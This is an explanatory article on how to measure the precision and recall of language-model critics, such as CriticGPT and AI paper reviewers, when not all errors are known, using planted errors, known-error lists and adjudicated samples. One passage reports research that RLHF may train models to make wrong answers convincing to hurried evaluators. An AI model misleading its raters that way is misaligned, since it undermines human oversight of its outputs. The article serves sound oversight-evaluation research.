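# Measuring the quality of critiques when not all errors are known

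## What has to be measured, and why part of it cannot be counted

A critic model is a language model that takes a question and an answer to it, and writes down what is wrong with the answer. The answer may come from a person or another model, and it may be a summary, a piece of code or an essay. The critic's output, called a critique, consists of one or more flags, each a claim that a particular passage contains a problem. Anyone who relies on a critic needs to know how often its flags are right and how many errors it misses. Both can be counted when there is an answer key. On open-ended tasks, nobody has a full list of the errors, so the number missed cannot be counted directly.

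*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) includes a critique that flags both a serious error and a quibble. The task was to write a Python function that opens files but refuses any outside a folder named "/safedir". The answer checks only whether the file's path begins with the folder's name. The critic quotes that line and objects that a similarly named folder would pass the check, which is true and serious (a path into "/safedir2" also begins with "/safedir"). It also objects that the function opens files only for reading, though the task didn't require anything else. A measure of critique quality has to account for both kinds of flag.

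### Why developers want critics

The demand for critics comes largely from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots. People rate or compare a model's answers. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to imitate those ratings, then trains the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters approve answers with a certain kind of error, the reward model learns to score such answers highly, and training pushes the first model towards making the same error.

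RLHF therefore depends on raters noticing errors, and raters notice fewer as answers get harder. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that as ChatGPT became more accurate, its remaining mistakes became subtler and trainers had more trouble spotting them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested raters on a simpler task, checking single sentences written by Google's Gemini models for factual accuracy. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and a majority vote of raters 80.6%, but on the 280 sentences where an AI fact-checker was least confident, the majority vote was right only 71.3% of the time. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items relevant to AI safety, and unassisted committees of three were right on 62.5%. The researchers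 chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, so this figure doesn't estimate how raters do in general, but it does show that such tasks are not hard to find.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) makes a stronger, disputed claim that RLHF itself makes wrong answers more convincing. In one reading-comprehension set-up, evaluators with three minutes per question approved 46.7% of wrong answers before RLHF and 70.2% after it. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) traced much of this result to faults in the training code, which cut the stories so short that the model could not have known the answer to about 86–88% of the questions. With the faults fixed in that set-up, training instead raised the model's accuracy to 72%. The post accepts that RLHF creates an incentive to mislead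 raters, and it does not include a rerun of the human study. Its criticism does not affect the finding that hurried evaluators approved nearly half of the wrong answers even before RLHF.

Critics are meant to help because checking a stated objection is often easier than finding the error unaided. Two OpenAI studies measured this benefit. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries of short texts, and found that people who saw the models' critiques reported about 50% more flaws than people working alone. They also had writers hide a flaw in a summary, which readers without help found 27% of the time.

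McAleese and colleagues moved from summaries to code with CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family that they trained with RLHF. They asked paid contractors whether each critique identified a particular known bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problem, and whether it contained nitpicks or invented bugs. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) credits CriticGPT with shaping the methods behind OpenAI's later code reviewer, which was handling more than 100,000 external code changes a day by October 2025.

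### The four cells

Suppose that each answer either contains an error or does not, and that a critic either flags it or does not. Each answer then falls into one of four cells.

| | Answer contains a real error | Answer contains no error |
|---|---|---|
| **Critic flags it** | *a*: correct flags | *b*: false alarms |
| **Critic leaves it alone** | *c*: missed errors | *d*: correct silences |

Four quantities follow from the table:

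- precision = *a* / (*a* + *b*), the share of flags that are right;
- recall = *a* / (*a* + *c*), the share of real errors that the critic points out;
- false-alarm rate = *b* / (*b* + *d*), the share of clean answers that the critic flags anyway;
- prevalence = (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*), the share of answers that contain an error at all.

The false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of clean answers. It is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are wrong, which is the number of false alarms divided by the number of flags, or one minus the precision. The two can differ greatly.

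An evaluator can fill the top row by checking whether each flag is right. This is slow, and the people doing it may disagree or be wrong, but there is a limited number of flags to check. Precision can be calculated from this row alone. The other three quantities all need the bottom row, where the evaluator knows the total (all the answers minus the flagged ones) but not how many are missed errors and how many are correct silences.

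For some tasks, reading the unflagged answers too is a good plan. But the case for having a critic was that people overlook errors in these answers, and the same people, or people much like them, would be doing the reading. McAleese and colleagues put bugs into code on purpose partly because contractors may struggle to spot important issues that the critiques miss.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a GPT-5-based checker over published AI papers. To measure its precision, they reviewed all 316 of its flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2%. They couldn't measure recall the same way, because nobody knows how many mistakes those 60 papers contain. Instead, they inserted 90 mistakes into copies of other papers, and the checker caught 60.0% of them. This is a catch rate, the share of errors on a known list that the checker finds, and it equals recall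 only if the listed errors are about as hard to find as naturally occurring ones. Trębacz and colleagues face the same limit. They test their reviewer's recall on issues that people had already identified, and note that the test cannot show whether any new issue the reviewer raises is right.

Medical screening tests have this problem. Doctors recommend a biopsy, the definitive check for prostate cancer, only to men whose blood test exceeds a threshold, so they learn little about cancer among the men below it. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* uses this as its typical example of "verification bias", in which the test result determines whose true condition gets checked. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, if only positive cases get the definitive check, the test's sensitivity (the medical term for recall) and its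 false alarm rate both come out too high.

### Answers, errors and flags

Real critiques do not fit the table neatly, because an answer can contain several errors and a critique can contain several flags. Suppose an answer has three errors and a critic writes four flags. Two flags describe the same error, one describes another error, and one is false. If we count answers, the critic succeeded, because it flagged a bad answer for a good reason. If we count errors, it found two of three, and if we count flags, it was right three times out of four. All three counts are legitimate, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

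Whether to count by answer, by error or by flag usually depends on what the measurement is for. Somebody deciding which answers to keep out of a training set can count by answer. Somebody who has to repair the answers needs the count by error, and somebody who reads the critiques cares about the number of flags, since each one takes time. False-alarm rates really only work by answer, because clean answers can be counted, but there is no natural way to count the places in a text where a critic could have raised a false objection and didn't.

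Published evaluations often use different units for different measures, with good reason. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested code-review agents on 174 code changes, each with one known defect, and scored detection per code change and usefulness per comment. Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1% of the known defects, and 78.0% of its comments were useful. These figures are compatible, but the 78.0% is not quite a precision, because useful comments include sound style suggestions as well as correct reports of other defects. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) likewise counts detections per task and findings individually. It warns against treating every unmatched finding as false, because the list of vulnerabilities is incomplete and several findings may describe the same defect.

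Errors also differ in severity. Of the 263 mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues confirmed, the human reviewers judged 86 substantive, meaning that they could change a result or mislead a reader. If only those count as errors, the checker's precision drops from 83% to 27%, although its flags are the same. Recall also depends on severity. In the tests by Pereira and colleagues, an agent built on GPT-5.2 found 45.8% of high-severity defects and 27.0% of medium ones, so its overall score depends on the mix of defects in the test. Trębacz and colleagues weigh the benefit of a correct finding against the effort of verifying it and the damage of a false alarm. By that measure, a correct remark about a typo in somebody's private notebook may have negative value. True but trivial flags like this are usually called nitpicks. An evaluator has to decide what counts as a serious error before counting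 anything.

### An invented example

With an invented case the truth can be laid on the table. Raters have marked 1,000 answers flawless. In fact 200 of them contain one serious error each, and the other 800 are clean. Critic A reads all 1,000 and flags 300, never writing more than one flag per answer. On 120 of the flagged answers there is a real error and the flag names it; the remaining 180 flags fall on clean answers. (One error and at most one flag per answer means that the three ways of counting agree, which real data will not oblige with.)

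| | Real error | No error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| **Not flagged** | 80 | 620 | 700 |
| **Total** | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Critic A's precision is 120/300, or 40%. Its recall is 120/200, or 60%. Its false-alarm rate is 180/800, or 22.5%, although 60% of its flags are wrong. Prevalence is 20%.

Precision depends on the set of answers as much as on the critic. If Critic A reviews another 1,000 answers, of which only 50 contain an error, and its recall and false-alarm rate stay the same, it flags 30 answers correctly and about 214 incorrectly. Its precision falls to 12% because fewer of the answers contain errors.

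The evaluator, however, does not have the table. Suppose the evaluator checks all 300 flags without error and finds that 120 are right and 180 are wrong. If *c* is the number of errors among the 700 answers that Critic A did not flag, recall is 120 / (120 + *c*), and the evaluator cannot determine *c* from the flags.

| Errors among the 700 unflagged answers | Errors in all | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
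|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 133 | 40% | 90% | 20.8% |
| 80 (the truth) | 200 | 40% | 60% | 22.5% |
| 280 | 400 | 40% | 30% | 30.0% |

The same 120 correct flags could come from a critic that catches nine errors in ten or one that catches three in ten. In principle, recall could be anywhere from 15%, if every unflagged answer is bad, to 100%, if they are all clean. An evaluator who counts only the answers whose status is certain leaves out the unflagged ones and gets a recall of 120/120 and a false-alarm rate of 180/180. Both rates are 100% only because nobody checked the unflagged answers.

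A larger sample of the unflagged pile does not solve this by itself, because the person reading it can also miss errors. Suppose a second reader takes 100 of the 700 at random. On average, about 11 of them contain an error, and a reader who found them all would give the evaluator a decent estimate. But if the reader finds only one error in four, close to what unaided readers managed on the deliberately misleading summaries of Saunders and colleagues, they report about three. The evaluator scales that up to 20 in the 700 and calculates Critic A's recall as 120/140, or 86%, when the true figure is 60%. Reading all 700 at the same rate of success would make the evaluator more confident in the estimate, but it would still be 86%.

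## Scoring a critic on errors that were planted or already found

To measure a catch rate, an evaluator needs texts in which some of the errors are known. The evaluator can insert errors into texts or collect texts in which people have already found errors.

In the invented example, the evaluator has specialists pick another 100 answers, confirm that they are clean, and edit one serious error into each. Critic A points out 75 of these errors, a catch rate of 75%, while its recall on the real errors is 60%. A gap like this can come from the choice of texts, the errors themselves, how the evaluator runs the critic, or how the critic's flags are matched to the list.

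### How OpenAI planted bugs for CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues took questions and ChatGPT answers from OpenAI's training pipeline. They kept answers in which at least half of the lines were Python, and used only the largest block of code in each. Contractors then inserted subtle bugs into the code, a step the researchers call tampering, and described each bug as if they had just found it while reviewing the code. These descriptions served as the list of reference errors.

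Contractors also had to check that each bug was not too easy to find, by running an existing critic on the edited code three times and seeing whether it missed the bug at least once. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably harder to find, both for critics and for themselves.

The rule mostly removes very obvious bugs. If a critic catches a bug with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the bug passes the check with probability 1 − *p*³. A bug the critic catches half the time passes 87.5% of the time, and one it catches 90% of the time still passes 27% of the time. The rule also selects bugs that are hard for one particular critic, which puts that critic at a disadvantage in later comparisons with other critics. OpenAI changed the critic used in the check twice during data collection, so the bugs were not all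 checked against the same model.

Contractors scored four critiques of the same code at once, without knowing who or what had written them. They read the description of the bug and answered the question "Did this critique point out the particular problem described just above?" for each critique, on a scale from 1 (definitely missed) to 7 (definitely included), with 4 for unsure. This score is called critique-bug inclusion. If the code contained several inserted bugs, contractors gave a separate score for each bug.

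Checking a critique against a description of a known bug is easier than judging the critique as a whole, because the rater compares two short texts and does not have to find anything in the code. Raters can still be biased. When training data was being collected, contractors rated critiques made from their own bug descriptions alongside the models' critiques, and they tended to rate their own more highly than independent raters did. For this reason, nobody in the evaluation rated a critique they had written.

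By this measure, CriticGPT and the ordinary ChatGPT of 2024 both caught substantially more inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code unaided. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per example.

### Inserted bugs against natural ones

McAleese and colleagues had a second test set of programming answers that a rater had scored low while pointing out a clear problem. These bugs are natural, since a model produced them in ordinary use, but the rater had already noticed them.

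Raters judged critiques by unaided contractors comprehensive more often on the natural bugs than on the inserted ones, which suggests that the natural bugs are easier to catch. They also rated the inserted bugs as more severe. Neither set contains the natural bugs that nobody noticed, which are the ones an evaluator most needs to know about.

The researchers plotted each model's critique-bug inclusion on inserted bugs against its comprehensiveness on natural ones to see whether success on one set carried over to the other. Comprehensiveness here means how often raters thought the model had missed no clear and severe problem. The researchers give no correlation, but a search procedure that produces longer critiques and picks the best of them generally improved both scores. The benefits of training carried over less well. Relative to ChatGPT, CriticGPT without the search procedure did better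 on inserted bugs than on natural ones, where it could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT. The researchers say it had learned to omit many types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs.

Most of CriticGPT's training data came from tampering, so the critic learned from the same kind of bug that the main test used. A developer who trains a critic on planted errors should expect its catch rate on planted errors to rise faster than its recall. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the plot's two axes differ in both the bugs and the question put to the raters. A critique can include the known bug and still lose marks for comprehensiveness by missing another. The researchers give two other reasons for the trained critic's weaker results on natural bugs: it made fewer and more cautious claims, and it had less training compute than ChatGPT.

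### Planting errors in scientific papers

In 2026 several groups used planted errors to test AI systems that review scientific papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, listed 62 kinds of error and planted 100 errors in ten open-access psychology papers. The first attempt failed because the errors were too basic and the models found them immediately. When critics of different strength all score near 100%, the test can't be used to rank them and needs harder errors. Litvak made the set harder partly by deleting text, such as the sentence that explained how one paper's main outcome was calculated.

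Writing errors by hand is slow, so other groups had language models do it. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted 3,365 errors in 74 papers from eight fields. A program picked out equations, proofs and claims that could be altered, Gemini 3 Flash wrote the altered versions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 threw out those that looked like typos or did not contradict anything. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. The errors were of four types (citations, numbers, mathematics and general issues) and three levels of severity. Mathematical errors, for example, could range from subtle (a wrong sign on a minor term) to blatant (an equation whose units make no sense). The researchers spread each paper's errors over three copies, at most four to a copy, so that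 no copy had an implausible number of them.

In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) graded severity differently, by an error's distance from a paper's main claims. They had a model map how the claims and evidence in each paper support one another, then planted 1,164 contradictions at different distances in 257 papers. Their own reviewer, built on Claude Sonnet 4, caught 61% of the contradictions in main claims and 13% of those four steps away.

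Someone has to check that planted errors are real errors. Nguyen and colleagues audited 40 of theirs by hand and judged 33 valid (82.5%), five ambiguous and two not errors at all. Invalid ones affect the score, since a good critic should ignore them. Their best system caught 71.6% of the listed errors. If 17.5% of the list were invalid, counting the ambiguous cases, and the system had ignored all of those, it would have caught about 87% of the valid errors. If only the 5% that were clearly not errors are removed, the figure is about 75%.

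An error also has to be detectable from what the critic can see. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning manuscripts and made sure each manuscript still contained evidence against the error. For instance, if the abstract was changed to claim a 2.5-fold speed-up, the results still showed 2.25. Without this check, a critic may miss an error only because the manuscript gives no way to detect it.

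### Signs of editing

Planting an error can leave traces in the text, and a critic that notices them will score well without understanding the error. Teo and colleagues had people read 50 of their planted contradictions. The readers judged that 34% did not fit coherently with the surrounding sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously machine-written. A critic could flag the incoherent ones because they read oddly, which genuine mistakes may not do.

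McAleese and colleagues looked for such traces by training classifiers to tell tampered code from untampered code. Small classifiers did poorly, which suggests that the inserted bugs had no trivial giveaway. Larger ones did steadily better, but this is hard to interpret because a large model may recognise tampered code by its bugs, as a critic should. On the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time, so they were not simply relying on the clues the classifier used.

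Another test would be to have the people or model that planted the errors also reword other passages without changing what they claim. If the critic flags the reworded passages much more often than untouched ones, it probably flags some of the planted errors only because the text was edited.

Nguyen and colleagues warn that the models that write and check the errors may share habits with the models under test. The list would then contain too many mistakes that language models notice easily, and the tested models' catch rates would overstate their performance on the errors that experts care about. Proofreading the list would not reveal this problem.

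### Running the critic

The critic should not be able to look up or remember the original text, because comparing it with the altered version would reveal the planted error. Zubeldia and colleagues used papers posted after the training cutoffs of all the models. Teo and colleagues switched off their reviewer's literature search for this test.

The prompt can change a critic's catch rate as much as the choice of model does. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 either a one-sentence request for a referee report or detailed instructions on what to check. With the detailed instructions, its catch rate on the machine-learning papers rose from 43.9% to 72.2%. GPT-5.5's rate on the astrophysics papers barely rose, from 60.5% to 61.3%. Alharbi found a similar effect with two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, which caught 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review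 and 22.2% when told to cross-check numbers and figures. A catch rate therefore describes a model together with its instructions, and is a poor guide to how the critic will perform with different ones.

Telling a critic how many errors a text contains can raise its score without making its corrections much better. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models short essay passages with known language errors, and in some prompts stated how many errors there were. One score compared only the number of errors reported with the number known. Stating the true number raised this score by an average of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. A second score, based on whether the corrections were right, rose by only 0.04. The effect was strong in the GPT and Claude models tested, up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and weak in the two Gemini models.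 In one case, GPT-4o was told that a passage with four errors had six, and it made one valid correction and five unsupported ones. Yang advises leaving the number out of the prompt and scoring where the errors are as well as how many there are.

### Matching flags to the list

After the critic writes its flags, somebody has to decide which ones describe a listed error. A flag can point to the right passage but give the wrong reason, or raise a vague doubt that happens to cover the error. If the matching is loose, the critic gets credit for errors it did not find.

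Nguyen and colleagues match comments to errors in two stages. First, the passage quoted in a comment must overlap enough with the altered text. A language model then rates from 1 to 5 whether the explanation identifies the same error, and a rating of 3 or more counts as a catch. They tried different overlap requirements on 58 errors in mathematics papers. The strictest gave 23 catches, the loosest 27 and their chosen setting 25, so the catch rate varied from 40% to 47% depending on the overlap requirement.

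The wording of the question given to the judge can matter more. Teo and colleagues also tested reviewers on 211 papers that their authors had withdrawn with a stated reason. Their own reviewer scored 16.1% when they asked the judge, OpenAI's o3, whether a review raised exactly the same problem as the authors' note, and 26.1% when they asked whether it raised a similar problem. One disputed case shows why neither wording is clearly right. The paper had been withdrawn because of a flaw in Lemma 9, and the reviewer wrote that the correctness of Lemmas 7 and 9 had not been convincingly established. An author would find that comment useful, but it does not show that the reviewer had found the flaw.

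Model judges sometimes credit a review with catching an error it missed and sometimes overlook a real catch, and an evaluator can measure how often each happens. Teo and colleagues gave several judges reviews of the unmodified papers and asked whether each review had caught the contradiction that the researchers were going to plant. The right answer was always no, but Gemini 2.5 Pro answered yes in about 7% of cases and o3 in 0.1%. The researchers also selected 50 reviews that had caught a contradiction, and o3 recognised the catch 86.8% of the time.

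These two rates allow a correction. Let *s* be the share of true catches that the judge recognises, *f* the share of misses that it wrongly counts as catches, and *r* the true catch rate. Then

observed catch rate = *s* · *r* + *f* · (1 − *r*), so *r* = (observed catch rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

With one review per paper, Teo and colleagues' reviewer had an observed catch rate of 28.3%. Correcting for o3's two error rates raises this to about 32.5%. False matches distort catch rates most when the rates are low. Three older review systems in the same test scored around 6%, and a judge that wrongly accepted 7% of misses would have roughly doubled their scores.

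Agreement among several model judges is weaker evidence than a check against people. Zubeldia and colleagues used a panel of three models from different companies, which was unanimous in 93.5% of cases. But models can make the same mistake, and a person checked the matching for only one paper. Alharbi re-judged 63 matches by hand and agreed with the model judge on 92.1% of them. Litvak only spot-checked the matches.

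### The catch rate and its interval

The catch rate needs an interval because a different set of planted errors could have given a somewhat different score. For Critic A's 75 out of 100, the usual 95% interval runs from about 66% to 82%. Critic A's recall on the real errors, 60%, lies outside it. The interval accounts for chance in which errors the specialists planted, assuming they would keep planting the same kind, but not for the possibility that real errors are of a different kind. Planting 10,000 errors would shrink the interval to less than two points around 75%, which would still exclude 60%.

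The ordinary interval is also too narrow when several errors come from the same text. A critic that handles a paper's notation well will probably catch several of its errors. Nguyen and colleagues therefore draw whole papers at random, with replacement, until they have as many as they started with. They calculate the catch rate for this set, repeat the process 5,000 times, and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Zubeldia and colleagues do much the same.

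| Test | Planted errors | System and models | Catch rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 100 in 10 psychology papers | GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, run in June 2026 | 71% (none given) |
| Nguyen and colleagues | errors in 24 of the 74 papers, eight fields | OpenAIReview, an open-source reviewer, with GPT-5.5 | 71.6% (65.6–76.9%) |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 177 in 15 papers | Skepthical, the researchers' own reviewer, April 2026 version, using Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 | 70.6% (64.4–76.8%) |
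| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 180 in 15 papers | GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | 81.1% (75.8–86.4%) |
| Teo and colleagues | 1,164 in 257 machine-learning papers | the researchers' own reviewer with Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, four reviews per paper | 41.0% (none given) |

Each row gives the best system in that test. The similar figures in the first three rows are partly a coincidence, since the tests differ in their errors, fields and matching rules. Systems varied widely within each test. In Litvak's test, the commercial tool Reviewer3 caught 30 errors, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52, and GPT-5.4, tested three months before GPT-5.5, caught 60. Litvak does not treat gaps of a few errors as meaningful.

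A system can also raise its catch rate by writing more. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors in Litvak's ten papers with 512 comments, while Reviewer3 caught 30 with 125. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques that made more claims were more likely to include a given bug. Reports of a catch rate should therefore include the number of flags and preferably some measure of false alarms, such as the share of wrong flags on clean copies that Zubeldia and colleagues report.

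The overall figure also doesn't show how much detection varies by type of error. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, the best system caught 85.2% of errors in experimental design or analysis but 47.3% of small changes to equations. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 79.5% of the numerical errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted in astrophysics papers but only 18.2% of the citation errors. It caught 57.8% of the citation errors in machine-learning papers, and the researchers suggest this is because the models have better knowledge of that literature.

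Omissions are especially easy to leave out of such a test, because the natural way to plant an error is to change a passage, which the critic can then point to. An omission leaves no passage to point to. Of Litvak's 100 errors, the seven that no system caught were all deletions. One paper, for example, had lost its statements about preregistration and reporting all measures, and no system asked about them. A test made only of altered passages would have produced higher scores and would not have revealed this weakness.

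### Lists of errors that people had already found

An evaluator can avoid artificial errors by using natural ones that people have already found. However, this includes only the errors people noticed, which may be quite different from the full set of errors.

Suppose readers have found 50 of the 200 real errors in the invented example, mostly the more obvious ones. Critic A catches 45 of these 50 and 75 of the 150 that the readers missed, so its true catch rate is 60%. Its catch rate on the known errors is 90%, which is further from the true rate than its score on planted errors was, even though all the known errors are real.

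OpenAI tested its code reviewer against a list of this kind. Trębacz and colleagues took issues that an earlier review model had raised and people had verified, and measured how many of them GPT-5.1-Codex found with different amounts of computation. Even with a small fraction of the computation needed to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the severe issues. It did better on code written by people than on code written by Codex. The test can't judge new findings, and its list leaves out any issue that the earlier model could not detect. It is therefore good at showing whether a newer or cheaper reviewer has lost an ability that the old one had, but much less informative about blind spots that the two share.

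Cleaning a list of known errors does not necessarily make it more representative. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,269 code-review tasks with the defects that human reviewers had raised, and removed any code change that later turned out to have introduced a bug. This makes the list more complete for the remaining changes, but it also removes the cases in which reviewers are known to have overlooked something, so a critic that is good at finding what reviewers overlook gets no credit for it on this set.

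Human lists can also make a critic look very bad. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied changes to the plain-language files that tell coding agents how to behave in a project. They collected 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised about such changes. Three AI reviewers (Codex with GPT-5.5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4-pro) recovered between 1.3% and 3.9% of them. A concern counted as recovered only if a quotation from the AI review raised the same concern in the same direction. For comparison, they cite benchmarks on ordinary code in which single tools recover 20–32% and 73–77%.

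Part of the reason is that many of these concerns are matters of judgment, such as whether a rule is needed at all, so an AI reviewer that doesn't raise one has not always missed an error. Still, authors acted on 71% of the concerns that all three systems missed and whose outcome is known. Omissions were again hard to catch. The largest group, 648 concerns, was about something the file left out, and the best system recovered 27 of them.

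Teo and colleagues tested the same review systems on planted contradictions and on withdrawn papers, which makes theirs the most direct comparison of planted and real mistakes among these studies. They conclude that all the systems do worse on real mistakes, but their figures only partly support this.

| System | Planted contradictions | Withdrawn papers, exactly the same problem | Withdrawn papers, a similar problem |
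|---|---|---|---|
| Their own reviewer (Claude Sonnet 4) | 28.3% with one review, 41.0% with four | 16.1% | 26.1% |
| LLM-Review (GPT-4.1) | 6.4% | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| AI Reviewer (o4-mini) | 6.5% | 9.0% | 13.7% |
| AgentReview (GPT-4o) | 6.0% | 5.7% | 18.5% |

The researchers' own reviewer and LLM-Review do worse on the withdrawn papers under either matching rule. AI Reviewer does better under both, and whether AgentReview does better or worse depends on the rule. The planted errors are in machine-learning papers, while the withdrawn papers come mostly from mathematics and physics and are often longer than the systems were designed for. The best system's drop is large enough to take seriously, but because of these differences, the table does not show how much of it is due to the errors being real.

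### Reweighting by type of error

A critic may catch some types of error more often than others. If the mix of types in the test differs from the mix among real errors, the evaluator can correct for this by weighting the critic's catch rate for each type by that type's estimated share of real errors.

The second of these is the difficult part, because the evaluator sees only the real errors that the critic flagged. Litvak suggests assuming that if critics catch only 10% of a type of error, there are ten times as many as they found. The evaluator of Critic A can do this with the 120 correct flags on the original 1,000 answers. Suppose that the planted errors and these 120 real ones divide into types as follows. The evaluator can't see the last column.

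| Type of error | Planted errors caught | Catch rate | Real errors caught | Estimated real errors | Actual real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | 45 of 50 | 90% | 52 | 58 | 60 |
| Faulty reasoning | 26 of 40 | 65% | 38 | 58 | 60 |
| Omission | 4 of 10 | 40% | 30 | 75 | 80 |
| **Total** | **75 of 100** | **75%** | **120** | **191** | **200** |

For each error type, the estimate is the number of real errors caught divided by the catch rate. The estimates total 191 errors, so the evaluator puts Critic A's recall at 120/191, or 63%, much closer to the true 60% than the original 75%. Most of the original gap arose because the specialists preferred to plant wrong facts, which Critic A is good at catching, while omissions are the most common real error. Using the mix of the 120 caught errors without dividing by the catch rates would give an estimate of 70%, which is too high because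 easy types are over-represented among caught errors.

The corrected figure is uncertain because the catch rate for omissions rests on only ten planted errors. Catching 4 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate between about 17% and 69%. The estimate of Critic A's recall runs from 41% to 75% over that range, even if the other two rates are exactly right. An evaluator who intends to reweight should plant enough errors of every type, including those that are awkward to plant.

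When the evaluator knows nothing about the real mix of error types, the recall rates by type give only a range for overall recall. For the best system tested by Nguyen and colleagues, overall recall would lie between 47% and 85%, whatever the mix of their four types. Even this range assumes that real errors of each type are as easy to catch as the planted ones and that there are no other types.

When the first assumption fails, reweighting does not help. Suppose the planted errors had the same mix of types as the 200 real ones, which are 100 wrong facts, 80 cases of faulty reasoning and 20 omissions. But the real errors are subtler, and Critic A catches 72, 42 and 6 of them, again 120 in all. Dividing these counts by the catch rates for planted errors gives an estimate of 160 errors and a recall of 75%, the same misleading figure the evaluator started with. Splitting each type by severity,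 as Zubeldia and colleagues do, may help if the evaluator can grade real and planted errors on the same scale.

Litvak's calculation also fails when no critic catches a particular type of error. Suppose a critic is identical to Critic A in the table above, except that it never notices omissions. It scores 71% on the planted errors, only four points lower than Critic A, because few of those errors were omissions. It catches 90 of the 200 real errors, a recall of 45%. None of its correct flags concerns an omission, so the evaluator has nothing to scale up for that type and estimates a total of 116 errors. Reweighting then gives a recall of 77%, which is further from the true 45% than the uncorrected 71%.

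## Telling false alarms from real errors that nobody had listed

After an evaluator matches a critic's flags to a list of reference errors, some flags are left over. These may be false alarms, but they may also describe real errors that are missing from the list, and finding such errors is the main reason for using a critic.

In the invented example, readers had found 50 of the 200 real errors. Critic A wrote 300 flags and caught 45 of those 50. An evaluator who treats the other 255 flags as false would calculate its precision as 45/300, or 15%. But 75 of those 255 flags point to real errors that the readers had missed, so the true precision is 120/300, or 40%.

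### Precision as a lower bound

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whether a model reviews a text better in a fresh session, without access to the conversation that produced the text. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean (code, technical documents and presentation scripts), planted five errors in each, and then reviewed them. In a fresh session it wrote an average of 4.5 flags per text, of which 1.4 matched a planted error. Song counts the other 3.1 as false and reports a precision of 31.5%. (This is the average of the figures for the individual reviews, so it differs slightly from 1.4/4.5.)

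The calculation is only right if the texts contained no errors besides the planted ones, and Song does not report checking this. There is some reason to suspect that they contained others. Song also used Claude to help draft the paper, and two later reviews of the draft in fresh sessions found 25 errors that nobody had planted, including wrong author names in 7 of the 15 references.

If *F* is the number of flags, *M* the number that match a reference error and *U* the number that describe a real but unlisted error, then

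precision = (*M* + *U*) / *F*, which is at least *M* / *F*.

Song's 31.5% is therefore a lower bound. If a third of the unmatched flags were right, the precision would be about 54%.

The bound holds only if the matched flags are correct. Song's matching program gives points for nearby line numbers, shared words and the same type of error, so it could credit a flag that is about a different problem on the same line. That would raise the figure, possibly above the true precision. The program may also miss real matches, because the fresh-session reviews were in English and the error descriptions were in Korean. Missed matches lower the figure, so it remains a valid lower bound but a less informative one.

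Lower bounds on precision can't rank critics either. When Claude reviewed a text a second time in the same session, its measured precision was 21.0%, against 26.2% for a single review. Song suggests that the second pass mostly added noise, but did not examine the added flags. Some of them may have marked real errors that nobody planted, and the true precision of either review could be anywhere from its lower bound to 100%. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this problem by not calculating precision in their planted-error test. They note that only experts could tell whether a comment on an unaltered passage was a false alarm or pointed to a real error in the original paper.

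### Adjudicating a sample of flags

To estimate the precision itself, someone has to adjudicate the unmatched flags, or a random sample of them, by deciding whether each is right. The evaluator of Critic A can accept the 45 matched flags and draw 100 of the other 255. Suppose experts judge these without mistakes and find 29 right. That scales up to 74 of the 255, and adding the 45 gives 119 of 300, or 40%, with a 95% interval from about 34% to 46%. Drawing 100 flags from all 300 and ignoring the list would have given a slightly wider interval, from about 32% to 48%.

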